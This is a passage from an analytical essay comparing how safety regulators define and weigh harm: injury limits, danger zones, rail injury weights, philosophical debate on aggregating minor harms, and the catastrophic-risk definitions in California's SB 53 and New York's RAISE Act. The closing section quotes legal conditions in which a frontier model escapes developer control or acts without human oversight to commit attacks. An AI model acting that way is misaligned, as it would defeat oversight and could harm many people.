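| Toxic gas that would make sensitive people cough or irritate their eyes or throat | 50 cpm |

The Department justified the injury limits by saying that society is concerned about injury as well as death, and that a risk of death may not fully reflect how much people differ in vulnerability. HSE gave much the same reasons in 1989 for using the dangerous dose instead of the risk of death, but the Department kept the risk of death and added the injury limits to it.

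At 4.7 kW/m², a person feels pain within 15 to 20 seconds and has at least second-degree burns after 30 seconds. The dose by then is about 240 tdu, roughly a quarter of HSE's dangerous dose. But the Department chose this level with a view to people who can't leave or find shelter. After two minutes they would receive about 945 tdu, so for them the injury limit is close to the point where deaths begin.

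The Department expects its blast limit of 70 mbar to injure one person in ten and kill nobody, but HSE has used the same pressure as its dangerous dose for vulnerable people.

For toxic gas, the Department concluded from experience that no single level would suit every chemical, so analysts have to justify one in each case. The level they choose can decide whether a site meets the injury limit. At a hospital 1,000 metres from the invented chlorine plant, the risk of death is 0.4 cpm, within the limit of 0.5. The large leak and the tank burst could both seriously injure a sensitive patient there, but their combined frequency of reaching the hospital is 5.5 cpm, within the injury limit of 10.

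The plant's small leak is much more frequent. On the earlier assumptions, and if the cloud takes half an hour to pass, the leak would expose people outside the hospital to about 5 ppm of chlorine. If the analyst decides that this would seriously injure someone with asthma, the risk of serious injury rises to 55.5 cpm and the hospital fails the injury limit. Even if not, 5 ppm would make people cough, and 55.5 cpm is just above the limit for irritation.

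HSE would advise against a large hospital at the same spot because of the rare tank burst. Under the New South Wales limits, the main reason to object would be the frequent small leak. A separate injury limit can therefore draw attention to a different accident, which would give the operator a reason to fix the pipework as well as the tank.

The limits still don't account for how many people an accident would injure. A fire expected once in 25,000 years has a frequency of 40 cpm, so it doesn't breach the heat limit, whether it would burn 20 people or 2,000. The Department's provisional guideline for societal risk doesn't fill this gap because it covers only deaths. The Department explained that adding up or comparing the risks of large accidents may require weighting factors, and that there were no generally agreed values for them.

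The injury limits also do not combine different hazards, whereas the Department's limit on the risk of death covers fire, explosion and toxic gas together. A house could have an injury risk of almost 50 cpm from heat and almost 50 cpm from blast, nearly 100 cpm in all, and still meet both limits.

Councils treat all these figures as targets. If a site exceeds one, they consider whether its economic or social benefits justify the risk. The Department defended its heat limit as "achievable and appropriate", which suggests that it chose 50 cpm partly because industry could meet it. Singapore's *QRA Technical Guidance* (National Environment Agency, 2024) also has separate contours for the risk of injury and the risk of death.

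### Graded danger zones in France

French operators draw lines for three grades of harm but don't use a yearly risk to place them. Each line marks how far an effect of a given strength would reach if the accident happened. The thresholds come from a ministerial order, Ministère de l'écologie et du développement durable's *Arrêté du 29/09/05 relatif à l'évaluation et à la prise en compte* (2005):

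| Zone | Heat | Blast | Toxic gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant danger (irreversible effects) | 3 kW/m² or 600 tdu | 50 mbar | Irreversible effects begin |
| Grave danger (lethal effects) | 5 kW/m² or 1,000 tdu | 140 mbar | 1% die |
| Very grave danger (significant lethal effects) | 8 kW/m² or 1,800 tdu | 200 mbar | 5% die |

The two heat figures in each row agree for an exposure of about two minutes, while the Department in New South Wales was looking at the first 30 seconds. This difference explains why France counts 5 kW/m² as lethal and the Department treats almost the same heat as a cause of injury.

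The middle row matches HSE's dangerous doses for heat and blast, and 1,800 tdu is also HSE's SLOD for heat. HSE expects 1,800 tdu to kill half of the people exposed, but the French label for that dose corresponds to 5% deaths for toxic gas. On HSE's figures, heat would kill 5% at about 1,190 tdu. The ministry gave percentages only for gas, so it may not have meant the label to represent the same death rate in every column.

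The order has a fourth blast line at 20 mbar, where breaking windows can injure people. It has no thresholds for flying debris, because the ministry thought too little was known to model it. Operators must assess debris case by case, so the zones don't account for this cause of serious injury.

For the most hazardous sites, the three main lines mark the danger zones referred to in French environmental law. The order doesn't list what people may build in each zone. The government uses the operator's study to choose between emergency plans and land-use controls. To inform that choice, the operator must also state whether an accident would develop slowly enough for an emergency plan to protect the neighbours in time.

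The operator assesses frequency separately, putting each accident into one of five probability classes. If the class is uncertain, the operator must use the stricter one. The operator also grades the accident's severity outside the site under three headings: significant lethal effects, first lethal effects and irreversible effects. If the headings lead to different grades, the worst one applies.

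This rule doesn't add injuries to deaths, but it still requires comparing them. If a severity scale gives the same grade to 10 people in the lethal zone and 100 people in the zone of irreversible effects, it treats one person in the first zone as roughly equivalent to ten in the second. The rule also ignores any harm below the worst grade. An accident graded on its lethal effects keeps that grade whether the number of people facing irreversible effects is zero or just below the threshold for the next grade.

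The French scale does take account of how many people an accident could injure, unlike the New South Wales limits. Its weakness is that it grades accidents one at a time. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes the same problem with judging single events, since several accidents often contribute to the total risk. If three separate fires could each burn people at the same house once in 25,000 years, each has a frequency of 40 cpm. An analyst in New South Wales would add these to get 120 cpm and find that the risk at the house exceeds the limit of 50 cpm.

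### Dutch attention areas

The Dutch have kept their binding limit of 1 cpm on the risk of death at homes, schools and hospitals. Since the Environment and Planning Act took effect in January 2024, hazardous sites also have "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, where people inside a building might not have enough protection without extra measures. Councils must consider what an accident would do in these areas. *Kamerbrief aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2023), a set of ministry papers, describes them as areas for weighing options, with no ban on building.

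The three areas usually lie one inside another. The fire area is the smallest and the toxic-cloud area the largest, according to *Animatie Aandachtsgebieden Omgevingsplan* from IPLO, the government's information service on planning law. In a toxic-cloud area, buildings may need ventilation that people can shut off, and residents need to know what to do.

The ministry created the areas because councillors struggled with the older calculations of group risk, the Dutch term for societal risk, and often didn't explain how they weighed the results. With an attention area, a council can consider measures that would not change the calculated risk. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*, a draft decree from 2026, gives the examples of orienting a building so its escape routes lead away from the hazard and providing good access for emergency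 services.

A council must take group risk into account when it allows new buildings in an attention area. In fire and explosion areas, new buildings for very vulnerable people generally have to meet extra construction rules. Under the draft, councils could choose not to apply those rules to ordinary homes and offices.

The size of an attention area around a plant doesn't depend on how likely the accident is. Industry and the associations of provinces and municipalities wanted the areas to end where the risk of death fell below 0.01 cpm, or one in 100 million a year, arguing that they should cover only risks that really matter. Officials at the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat advised against the cut-off, and the responsible minister agreed. They thought a council needed to see the full reach of an accident, however unlikely, because a simple change of layout might make a whole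 area safer.

Cheap precautions can be worth taking against a very rare accident, but a council can't tell from a map without frequencies which precautions are worth paying for. The attention area also stays the same size if an operator makes a leak ten times rarer.

The ministry accepted a different limit on distance. For planning purposes, the toxic-cloud area ends at 1,500 metres because a council can do little useful over a larger area. The public map still shows the area's full extent, and officials planned to use a neutral colour that fades with distance to avoid alarming people. Along the main transport routes, the 2026 draft would set the toxic-cloud area at 300 metres.

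The boundary has also changed. Officials had based it on the concentration of gas inside a building, but in 2023 they decided that the length of exposure should count too. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat van 15 oktober 2025* (2025), a regulation in the government gazette, sets the boundary at the indoor dose a person would receive in 30 minutes at the "life-threatening value" for that period. Officials also chose ventilation rates that suit schools and hospitals, which need more fresh air than houses and so let in more gas. Industry preferred the rates for houses, which would have given smaller areas.

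A dose that threatens life is not a threshold for ordinary injury, and the group risk that councils must consider includes only deaths. The Dutch system therefore shows how far an accident could reach but sets no limit on injury itself, although the government lists preventing injuries among its aims.

### Three levels of harm for emergency planners

American officials define toxic injury in finer grades, but they use these definitions for emergencies. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *About Acute Exposure Guideline Levels (AEGLs)* defines three levels for each chemical. Above Level 1, people could have noticeable discomfort or irritation that goes away when the exposure ends. Above Level 2, they could suffer serious, lasting harm or be less able to escape. Above Level 3, their lives are in danger.

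Each level has a concentration for exposures of 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 8 hours. The levels are meant to protect children, elderly people and others who may be susceptible, though EPA accepts that some people with unusual sensitivities could react to lower concentrations. The American Industrial Hygiene Association has a similar scale of mild, serious and life-threatening effects. The National Academies' *Definitions of Current Exposure Guidance Levels* describes that scale as intended to protect "nearly all individuals".

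Level 2 includes a reduced ability to escape, which would be hard to express as a fraction of a death. Someone with streaming eyes may have no lasting injury, but the gas may kill them if they can't find the way out. A planner who knows where the gas would reach Level 2 can decide which streets to warn first.

These levels describe what a concentration could do to people but not how often a site may expose them to it, so they can't show whether a council should allow houses near a plant. They could, however, supply the definitions that the toxic limits in New South Wales lack. Level 2 roughly matches the Department's "seriously injurious" exposure, and Level 1 roughly matches its irritation. An analyst who combined Level 2 with the limit of 10 cpm and Level 1 with the limit of 50 cpm would have a complete rule for each chemical with published levels.

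### Choosing between sites that meet every limit

Separate limits let a council see which kind of harm is the problem. They also prevent an operator from using a low risk of death to excuse frequent injuries. The people who set the limits still have to judge how serious each harm is. In New South Wales, the limit for injurious heat at a home is 50 times the limit for death. That ratio reflects a view about how much more often burns may happen than deaths, but a site can't make up for too many deaths by causing fewer burns.

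The limits don't rank sites that meet them. Suppose a council can put new houses at one of two sites, each near a fuel depot. At the northern site, the yearly risk is 45 cpm for injurious heat and 0.1 cpm for death. At the southern site, it is 5 cpm for injurious heat and 0.9 cpm for death. Both meet the New South Wales limits. The northern site is better unless the council cares enough about burns to accept the higher risk of death at the southern site.

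The same difficulty arises when an operator has to decide how much to spend. Like HSE, the New South Wales Department of Planning wants risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, even at sites that meet every limit. Suppose an operator can afford either water sprays, which would reduce each neighbour's risk of burns by 30 cpm, or, for the same price, a stronger tank, which would reduce the risk of death by 0.3 cpm. The sprays are the better choice only if a burn counts for more than a hundredth of a death, so the operator can't choose consistently without putting some value on a burn.

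## How does injury weighting work, and when does it disagree with a threshold?

Britain's railway companies put a value on a burn, and on every other injury they record. They sort casualties into grades, give each grade a fixed fraction of a death as its weight, and add everything up:

Weighted total = w₁N₁ + w₂N₂ + w₃N₃ + …

Here N is the number of casualties in a grade and w is the weight of that grade. A death has a weight of 1, so the total is in fatality equivalents. If a serious injury has a weight of 0.1, an accident that kills two people and seriously injures 30 scores 2 + 3, or 5. The rail industry calls this measure Fatalities and Weighted Injuries.

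RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, also applies the measure to possible accidents, multiplying each one's score by how often it is expected to happen. An accident that scores 5 and is expected once in 50 years adds 0.1 to the yearly risk. One serious fall on a station staircase every year adds the same amount.

### The railway's current weights

The current weights took effect on 21 January 2021. According to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021), the main reason for the change was to align the injury grades with the 2013 regulations on which accidents employers must report. RSSB's glossary, *GB mainline railway*, defines the grades. The table applies them to an invented year at one railway company.

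| Grade | Weight | Casualties | Fatality equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year of the accident | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| "Specified" injury to a worker, such as a broken limb, an amputation or a severe burn | 0.125 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Passenger or member of the public who goes from the scene to hospital for treatment | 0.025 | 80 | 2.0 |
| Worker unable to do normal duties for more than seven days | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
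| Worker off normal duties for more than seven days through shock alone | 0.01 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Any other physical injury | 0.001 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| Any other case of shock | 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 2,377 | 8.0 |

The death makes up only an eighth of the total, and the 2,000 minor injuries count for twice as much as the death.

The weights depend partly on who is hurt and where they go afterwards. By these definitions, a track worker's broken leg counts as 0.125 of a death. A passenger's broken leg counts as 0.025 if they go straight from the station to hospital, and 0.001 if they go home first and see a doctor the next day. The hospital grade also includes people doctors send home within the hour, so its weight can only be a rough average.

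Under the older weights, a passenger who spent two nights in hospital counted as 0.1 of a death, and one who went to hospital from the scene and left the same day usually counted as 0.005. Both now count as 0.025. The change in 2021 could therefore have raised or lowered a company's total even if its accidents stayed the same, and anyone comparing 2019 with 2022 has to regrade the injuries from one of those years.

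The European Union uses a simpler measure. It counts each serious injury as 0.1 of a death and leaves out slight injuries, according to *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)*, a page from the EU's railway agency (ERA). Having so few grades makes countries easier to compare. *Common safety indicators* (2026), from Britain's Office of Rail and Road (ORR), ranks Britain lowest for deaths and weighted serious injuries in 2024 among the European countries it compares.

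### Where the weights come from

Most British weights derive from surveys that asked people how bad various injuries would be. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes the most important one, carried out for the Department of Transport in 1991. Interviewers asked 409 people to imagine that they had a particular road injury, and that a treatment would cure them at once if it worked and kill them if it failed. The highest chance of failure that a person would accept is that person's weight for the injury. Someone who would accept at most a 2% chance of death is treating 50 such injuries as equal to one death.

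The average answer was 2% of a death for an injury that heals fully within a few months, 5.5% for one with a slower recovery and 15% for one that leaves some permanent disability. The researchers weighted these and other answers by how common each injury was to get about 9.5% of a death for a typical serious road injury. *A valuation of road accidents and casualties in Great Britain* explains that the official figures also include medical costs and lost work, which bring a serious injury to slightly more than 10% of a death.

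The answers behind these averages were sharply divided. For the injury with the slower recovery, 75% of people refused the treatment if it carried any risk of death, so the average of 0.055 came entirely from the other quarter. Taken literally, the refusals mean that most people thought no number of these injuries could be as bad as one death.

However, the refusals may have reflected the question more than people's values. In 1997 researchers asked 167 people about almost the same injury, but said it would be fatal without treatment and offered two treatments. One had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them and would leave them with the injury. The other would cure them within days but was more likely to kill them. Only 16 people refused to accept any extra risk, and the average answer implied a weight of about 0.04. People seem much more willing to trade an injury against a risk of death when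 they can't avoid that risk altogether.

In 1991, the researchers had also asked people how much they would pay to avoid each injury. On average, the answers implied that preventing six of the mildest injuries was worth more than preventing one death. The Department found this so implausible that it used only the answers about treatment.

The weight for slight injuries was almost 1% of the weight for a death because the Department classed whiplash as slight, although it can cause months of pain. Whiplash accounted for up to a fifth of the cases. Respondents valued avoiding minor cuts and bruises at little more than £100, when the official value of preventing a death was about £744,000, which gives a weight of roughly 1 in 7,000.

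Rail accidents cause much less whiplash. From the early 1990s the rail industry gave a major injury a weight of 0.1 and a minor one 0.005. In 2008 it cut the weight to 0.001 for minor injuries that companies weren't legally required to report, and added weights for people who witness an accident and suffer shock.

The industry had hoped to base the revision on better evidence. RSSB's *The Weighting of Non-Fatal Injuries (T440)* was meant to give the weights a "clear robust justification", and in 2007 researchers ran an internet survey about rail injuries. Of 1,098 people who compared two minor injuries, 240 gave answers that implied a week's recovery at home was worse than a night in hospital and two weeks' recovery. Similar answers turned up throughout the sample. The exploratory research behind the 2008 weights instead drew on the 1991 survey of road injuries. The evidence for road casualties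 has also aged. TRL, a transport research company, noted that the method for measuring what people would pay to avoid road casualties had not changed since 1997.

The formula also counts 30 deaths in one crash the same as 30 deaths in separate accidents, and there is better evidence for this feature. In 1994 British Rail began to value deaths at £2 million, 2.8 times the road figure, where an accident could affect many people who had little control over the risk. But in a London Underground survey of 222 passengers, 67% disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. After later studies found similar results, the rail industry dropped the higher value in 2003. By contrast, doubling the number of people on a site roughly quadruples its score on HSE's scaled risk integral.

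### Why the method suits railways better than chemical releases

Injury weighting needs clear grades, a count of the casualties in each grade, and consistent reporting from year to year. In the invented year above, the total would fall from 8 to 7 if staff stopped recording half of the minor injuries, the same drop as if the death had been prevented. When RSSB (2011) reviewed injury reporting at Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, it examined changes in the ratio of lost-time injuries to major ones. If lost-time injuries fall while major injuries don't, staff may be under-reporting, because a few days off work are easier to leave out of the records than a broken leg.

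Railways have good reason to weight injuries. ORR's *Rail safety* (2025) recorded 14 deaths among passengers and the public and two among workers in the year to March 2025, excluding trespassers and suicides. Numbers that small rise and fall by chance, so a company can't tell from them whether its stations are becoming safer. Injuries are much more common, so it can see within a year or two whether a new handrail has reduced them.

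The rail industry also applies its weights to rare accidents such as derailments, using models based largely on past events. ORR's *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways 2024 to 2025* warns that such backward-looking measures do not always predict future problems, so the regulator also uses inspections and near-miss reports.

A planner dealing with a chlorine tank has much less data. There may never have been a large release at the site, so the planner has to use a model to estimate the number of casualties in every grade of severity. HSE publishes the toxic loads that would kill 1% and 50% of the people exposed, but no curve for the share of survivors who would be seriously injured. The American emergency levels can indicate the exposure at which serious injuries might begin, but not how many people would suffer them.

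Harm is easier to add up after an accident than before one. At Graniteville, the chlorine killed nine people, put 71 in hospital and sent at least 529 others to emergency departments. With weights of 0.1 for a hospital stay and 0.005 for a slight injury, the total is 9 + 7.1 + 2.6, or about 19 fatality equivalents. Counting all 1,304 known casualties who neither died nor stayed in hospital as slightly injured more than doubles the number of slight injuries, but raises the total by only a fifth, to about 23. Before the crash, an analyst would also have had to estimate the deaths and hospital cases, and errors in those affect the total much more.

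### Three releases compared

Suppose that a release of sulphur dioxide and a release of hydrogen fluoride each expose 1,000 people to twice the dangerous dose. On the probit lines used earlier, about 41 people die from the sulphur dioxide and 711 from the hydrogen fluoride. Assume that a fifth of the survivors are seriously injured and the rest slightly. A third release, of an irritant gas, stays below the dangerous dose everywhere but gives 20,000 people a cough and stinging eyes. The table first uses the railway's weights from the 1990s, 0.1 for a serious injury and 0.005 for a slight one, then lowers the weight for a slight injury to the present 0.001.

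| | Sulphur dioxide | Hydrogen fluoride | Irritant gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who receive a dangerous dose or worse | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Deaths | 41 | 711 | 0 |
| Serious injuries | 192 | 58 | 0 |
| Slight injuries | 767 | 231 | 20,000 |
| Fatality equivalents, slight injury at 0.005 | 64 | 718 | 100 |
| Fatality equivalents, slight injury at 0.001 | 61 | 717 | 20 |

By the threshold, the sulphur dioxide and hydrogen fluoride releases are equally bad, but by the weighted total, the hydrogen fluoride release is about 11 times worse. This could change which plant an inspector deals with first. If the sulphur dioxide escapes once in 10,000 years and the hydrogen fluoride once in 100,000, the sulphur dioxide plant is ten times as risky by the threshold. By the weighted total, the hydrogen fluoride plant is slightly riskier, at 0.0072 fatality equivalents a year against 0.0064. Counting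 only deaths would also put the hydrogen fluoride plant first, so an inspector could correct the threshold's ranking without weighting injuries.

The weights matter most for the irritant release, which counts for nothing under the threshold. With a weight of 0.005 for a slight injury, it is worse than the sulphur dioxide release, which kills 41 people, but with a weight of 0.001 it is only a third as bad. The order changes at about 0.003, and the evidence for the weights isn't nearly good enough to show whether the right weight is above or below that.

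The choice also affects spending. Rail companies convert fatality equivalents into money by multiplying them by the official value of preventing a death, which was about £1.65 million in the government's road figures for 2010. If the irritant escapes once in 1,000 years, preventing it is worth £165,000 a year at the higher weight and £33,000 at the lower one. A filter that costs £100,000 a year would be good value at the higher weight. At the lower weight, it would cost three times the benefit, and the operator could argue that the expense was grossly disproportionate.

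The choice of weight could also decide where people may build. Suppose the irritant reaches every home in a district once in 1,000 years. HSE would not object to more houses there, because nobody receives a dangerous dose. Under the separate injury limits in New South Wales, the district would fail, since its irritation risk is 1,000 cpm and the limit is 50 cpm. If a regulator instead limited each resident's weighted risk to 1 cpm of fatality equivalents, the district would fail at the higher weight, with 5 cpm, and just pass at the lower weight, with exactly 1 cpm.

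The assumption that a fifth of survivors are seriously hurt has less effect. The sulphur dioxide total would be about 50 if the true share were a twentieth and about 91 if it were a half, instead of 64. Over that range, the hydrogen fluoride total would stay between 714 and 726, because most of the people exposed die.

### Can enough coughs outweigh a death?

If a cough has a weight of 0.005, 200 people with a cough count as much as one death. Someone who finds this absurd might only want a smaller weight, or they might think that no number of coughs could equal a death, which would rule out every weight above zero.

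The philosopher Alastair Norcross (1997) argued in *Comparing Harms* that harms to different people can be added up, so that some finite number of mild headaches would be worse than one early death. He started with harms of similar severity. A broken ankle is worse than a sprained one, but enough people spraining an ankle is worse than one person breaking theirs. Likewise, enough mild headaches are worse than one sprain, and enough severe mutilations are worse than one death. If each of these steps is right, and if "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then enough headaches are worse than a death.

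To avoid the conclusion, someone must either deny that "worse than" is transitive or find a step that fails. The most obvious step to reject is the one from death to mutilation. But that implies that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everybody in the universe, which Norcross thought nobody could seriously believe.

Norcross also pointed out that people already accept deaths in exchange for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States, yet most people don't think the country is obliged to have one. He considered several ways this might differ from killing an innocent person to prevent headaches. One is that drivers choose to take the risk, but children in the back seat don't, and neither do people who die from the extra exhaust fumes.

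Another possible difference is that a high speed limit only lets people die, whereas Norcross's original example involved killing someone. He therefore imagined a man, Fred, who is taking a headache cure to a nearby town when he sees a baby drowning. If he stops to save it, he will miss his train and everyone in the town will have a headache for an hour. Fred wouldn't be killing the baby by walking on, but people find that just as wrong. This is a good reply, but it also shows how strong the opposing intuition is.

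A second argument is closer to the risks planners deal with. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, compared one death with five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying. The one death is better, because the risks would kill about five people on average. It also seems better for five million people to run that risk than for each of them to have a day-long headache. It follows that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

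The main objection is that the loss of a life may be a different kind of loss, which lesser harms can't add up to. Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, argued from an account of human well-being that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life. That means accepting a break somewhere in Norcross's chain, and it is hard to find a convincing place for it. I think the chain alone gives Norcross the stronger case, but his arguments support much smaller weights than the railway's.

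The five million headaches imply a weight of at least one five-millionth of a death for each, whereas railway weighting sets the slightest injuries at one thousandth. Norcross's view supports a weighted total that includes every harm, however small, with weights low enough to reflect how minor a headache or a cough is.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon resisted this kind of adding up in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his theory, a rule has to be one that nobody could reasonably reject, and objections to it come from individuals. If a rule would give 20,000 people a cough, each of them has a small objection, far weaker than that of one person who would die. Their objections can't be added together, because no one person suffers all 20,000 coughs.

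Comparing people strictly one at a time has the troubling implication that we should save one person from death rather than a million from paraplegia, because each paralysed person loses less than the one who dies. Scanlon allowed that numbers could matter when the lesser harm was serious enough, but it is hard to see how they can if only individual objections count. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has asked anyone with a mixed view of this kind to explain when adding up harms is appropriate.

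In regulation, Scanlon's approach favours a limit on each person's risk of death and a separate limit for serious injury. Preventing minor injuries, however many, would not justify relaxing the limit on risk of death. The New South Wales limits have this form, although they also cover irritation.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed counting a harm only if it is serious enough compared with the worst harm at stake. The decision-maker then adds up the harms that count, giving more weight to the more serious ones.

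Voorhoeve (2015) responded to Hausman in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* with a test of whether a lesser harm is serious enough to count against a greater one. In the test, a person can use their own medicine either to save themselves from the lesser harm or to save a stranger from the greater one. If morality allows them to put themselves first, the lesser harm counts. A person may keep the medicine to avoid paraplegia even though a stranger will die, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. No number of headaches can, because a person may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

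Many people seem to agree. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, 64% thought enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but headaches never could. 31% thought neither could, and 4% thought both could. Voorhoeve acknowledged that the sample was unrepresentative.

Hausman objected that existing health services all treat minor ailments, without much public opposition. Voorhoeve answered that a few minor ailments turn into serious ones, and that taxpayers may be willing to pay more for a service that covers them, so treating a cold need not take money away from saving a life. As a case where the two did compete, he cited Oregon, where officials in 1990 ranked treatments for Medicaid, the US public health programme for poor people, by cost-effectiveness. The public was outraged that they ranked capping teeth above treating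 fatal appendicitis. Hausman attributed the outrage to compassion for the people who would die, not to a rule like Voorhoeve's. Voorhoeve replied that his rule rests on compassion too.

The main objection to Voorhoeve's rule is that an option nobody will choose can change the decision. Suppose that losing a finger is serious enough to be weighed against paraplegia but not against death. Given a choice between saving a billion fingers and saving 1,000 people from paraplegia, the rule might favour the fingers. If it then becomes possible to save one person from death instead, the fingers no longer count and the rule favours the 1,000 people, even though the person facing death is not saved in either case.

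Voorhoeve compared this to a promise. Someone may keep their spare room empty, but not if they have promised it to a friend. They could still break the promise to take in an asylum seeker who needs the room more. The promise rules out leaving the room empty, even though the friend never stays. The example shows that this pattern can make sense in private life, but it would be awkward for a safety budget. A railway manager choosing between better handrails and better signals could have to reverse the decision because somebody added a third project to the list, even if the company never funded that project.

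Voorhoeve's view supports a weighted total with a minimum severity cut-off. For the sulphur dioxide release, that total would include the deaths and probably the serious injuries, but none of the 20,000 coughs when weighed against a death. The EU's railway measure is similar because it leaves out slight injuries altogether.

Voorhoeve's rule is also hard to apply to planning because Voorhoeve considered only choices whose results are certain. Before an accident, a resident near a chemical works might face a 3 cpm risk of death. Many people would accept a risk that small to avoid a painful cough, so the cough is serious enough to count against it. After the accident, somebody has died, and the cough counts for nothing compared with that death. A regulator using the rule would have to decide whether to compare the risks people run or the harms they end up with, and that decision could determine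 whether the 20,000 coughs count in full or not at all.

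## How do AI laws and company frameworks define the harm they limit?

AI laws in California and New York define a disaster as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property loss or damage. Minor injuries don't count toward the threshold, and a serious injury counts as much as a death.

### How two states arrived at 50 people

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws, gives the definition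 of a "catastrophic risk". It has four conditions:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. The developer's work on the model, or its use or release of the model, would "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. A single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
4. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

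An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators later halved it, but the findings at the start of the final act include no reason for the change.

New York made the same change after passing its law. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to a table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The table shortens California's clause to "50+ deaths", leaving out serious injuries, so it may have shortened New York's too. On 27 March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the old article and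 copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

The fourth condition makes the cause of a disaster matter as well as its size. Suppose a frontier model running a chemical works misreads a sensor and opens the wrong valve, and the gas kills 60 neighbours. The accident would probably fall outside the definition, because nobody was making a weapon, the model hadn't escaped anyone's control, and a person who made the same mistake wouldn't have committed murder or assault. HSE's dangerous dose applies regardless of who opened the valve or why, because the gas does the same harm.

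### Fifty deaths or 51 broken legs

California's clause works much like the dangerous dose. Both use a threshold to define who counts as a victim, and each person past it counts as one victim. HSE applies its threshold to the dose a person receives, whereas California applies its threshold to the injury itself. California also sets a second threshold for the number of victims.

The clause refers to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so an incident that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 others exceeds the threshold. If a broken leg is a serious injury, an incident in which 51 people each break a leg also exceeds it, while one that kills 50 people and injures nobody does not. With the railway's current weight of 0.125 for a worker's broken limb, the 51 broken legs come to about 6.4 fatality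 equivalents, compared with 50 for the deaths.

Harm above the legal threshold is not graded further, so an engineered disease that killed five million people would be in the same legal category as a gas release that put 51 people in hospital. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board objected to the words "or worse" in HSE's threshold for a similar reason, although the range of possible harm above HSE's threshold is far smaller.

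Neither California's act nor New York's amended article defines "serious injury". Both also use "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" in their reporting rules without defining them. The railway industry, by contrast, lists the injuries that belong in each of its grades.

The chlorine release at Graniteville shows how the definition of "serious injury" can determine whether an incident crosses the threshold. The release killed nine people and put 71 in hospital, 23 of them on ventilators. Suppose someone used a frontier model to cause a release with the same casualties. The total would be 80, above the threshold, if every hospital admission counted as a serious injury, but only 32, below the threshold, if just the patients on ventilators counted.

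A court could use medical records to settle the point after a disaster, but a developer has to settle it beforehand, when assessing whether its model could cause one. Serious injuries are harder to forecast than deaths, even for a chlorine release. A developer would have even less information for forecasting injuries from a cyberattack on a hospital's computers or a town's water supply.

### Forty deaths and $900 million

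The thresholds for people and money are joined by "or", so harm of one kind cannot make up for a shortfall in the other. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not count because it falls below both thresholds, although most people would think it worse than one that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody.

To add deaths to property damage, legislators would need to set a dollar value for each victim. If 50 victims and $1 billion in damage were equally bad, that value would be $20 million. The 40 deaths would then be 80% of the limit and the $900 million in property damage 90%, totaling 170%. New York's original threshold of 100 victims would have implied $10 million each. Neither figure is good evidence of how legislators value a life, because they may have chosen two round numbers without comparing them. Britain's rail companies can add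 deaths and money because they have an official value for preventing a death, which is several times lower than $20 million.

California and New York both define property as "tangible or intangible", which should cover data and software. New York excludes any fall in the value of shares. Suppose a cyberattack destroys $300 million of a company's data and reduces its market value by $5 billion. The damage would fall below New York's threshold. In California, a lawyer could argue that shares are intangible property and that their owners have lost more than $1 billion. The early California draft referred to "damage to rights in money or property", which might have made that argument easier.

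The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model helped ten unconnected poisoners who each killed six people, it would have contributed to 60 deaths without any incident reaching the threshold. By contrast, the railway's weighted total includes every accident in the year, and an HSE analyst adds up the risk from every accident that could reach a house. A single-incident threshold suits rare disasters, but it can miss a steady series of smaller harms from a product that millions of people use.

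### How likely is too likely?

A harm tolerance criterion sets how likely a specified harm may be before somebody must change or stop the activity. The two states specify the harm, but for its likelihood they give developers only the words "foreseeable and material", which neither state defines. HSE's contours, by contrast, show a yearly chance of 10, 1 or 0.3 in a million.

HSE's limit for mass accidents, 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, is a closer comparison. California's clause resembles that limit, but it also counts serious injuries and gives no frequency. One developer could decide that a catastrophe is an immaterial risk at 1 in 1,000 a year while another sets the threshold at 1 in 100,000, and the definition would give no basis for saying which was wrong.

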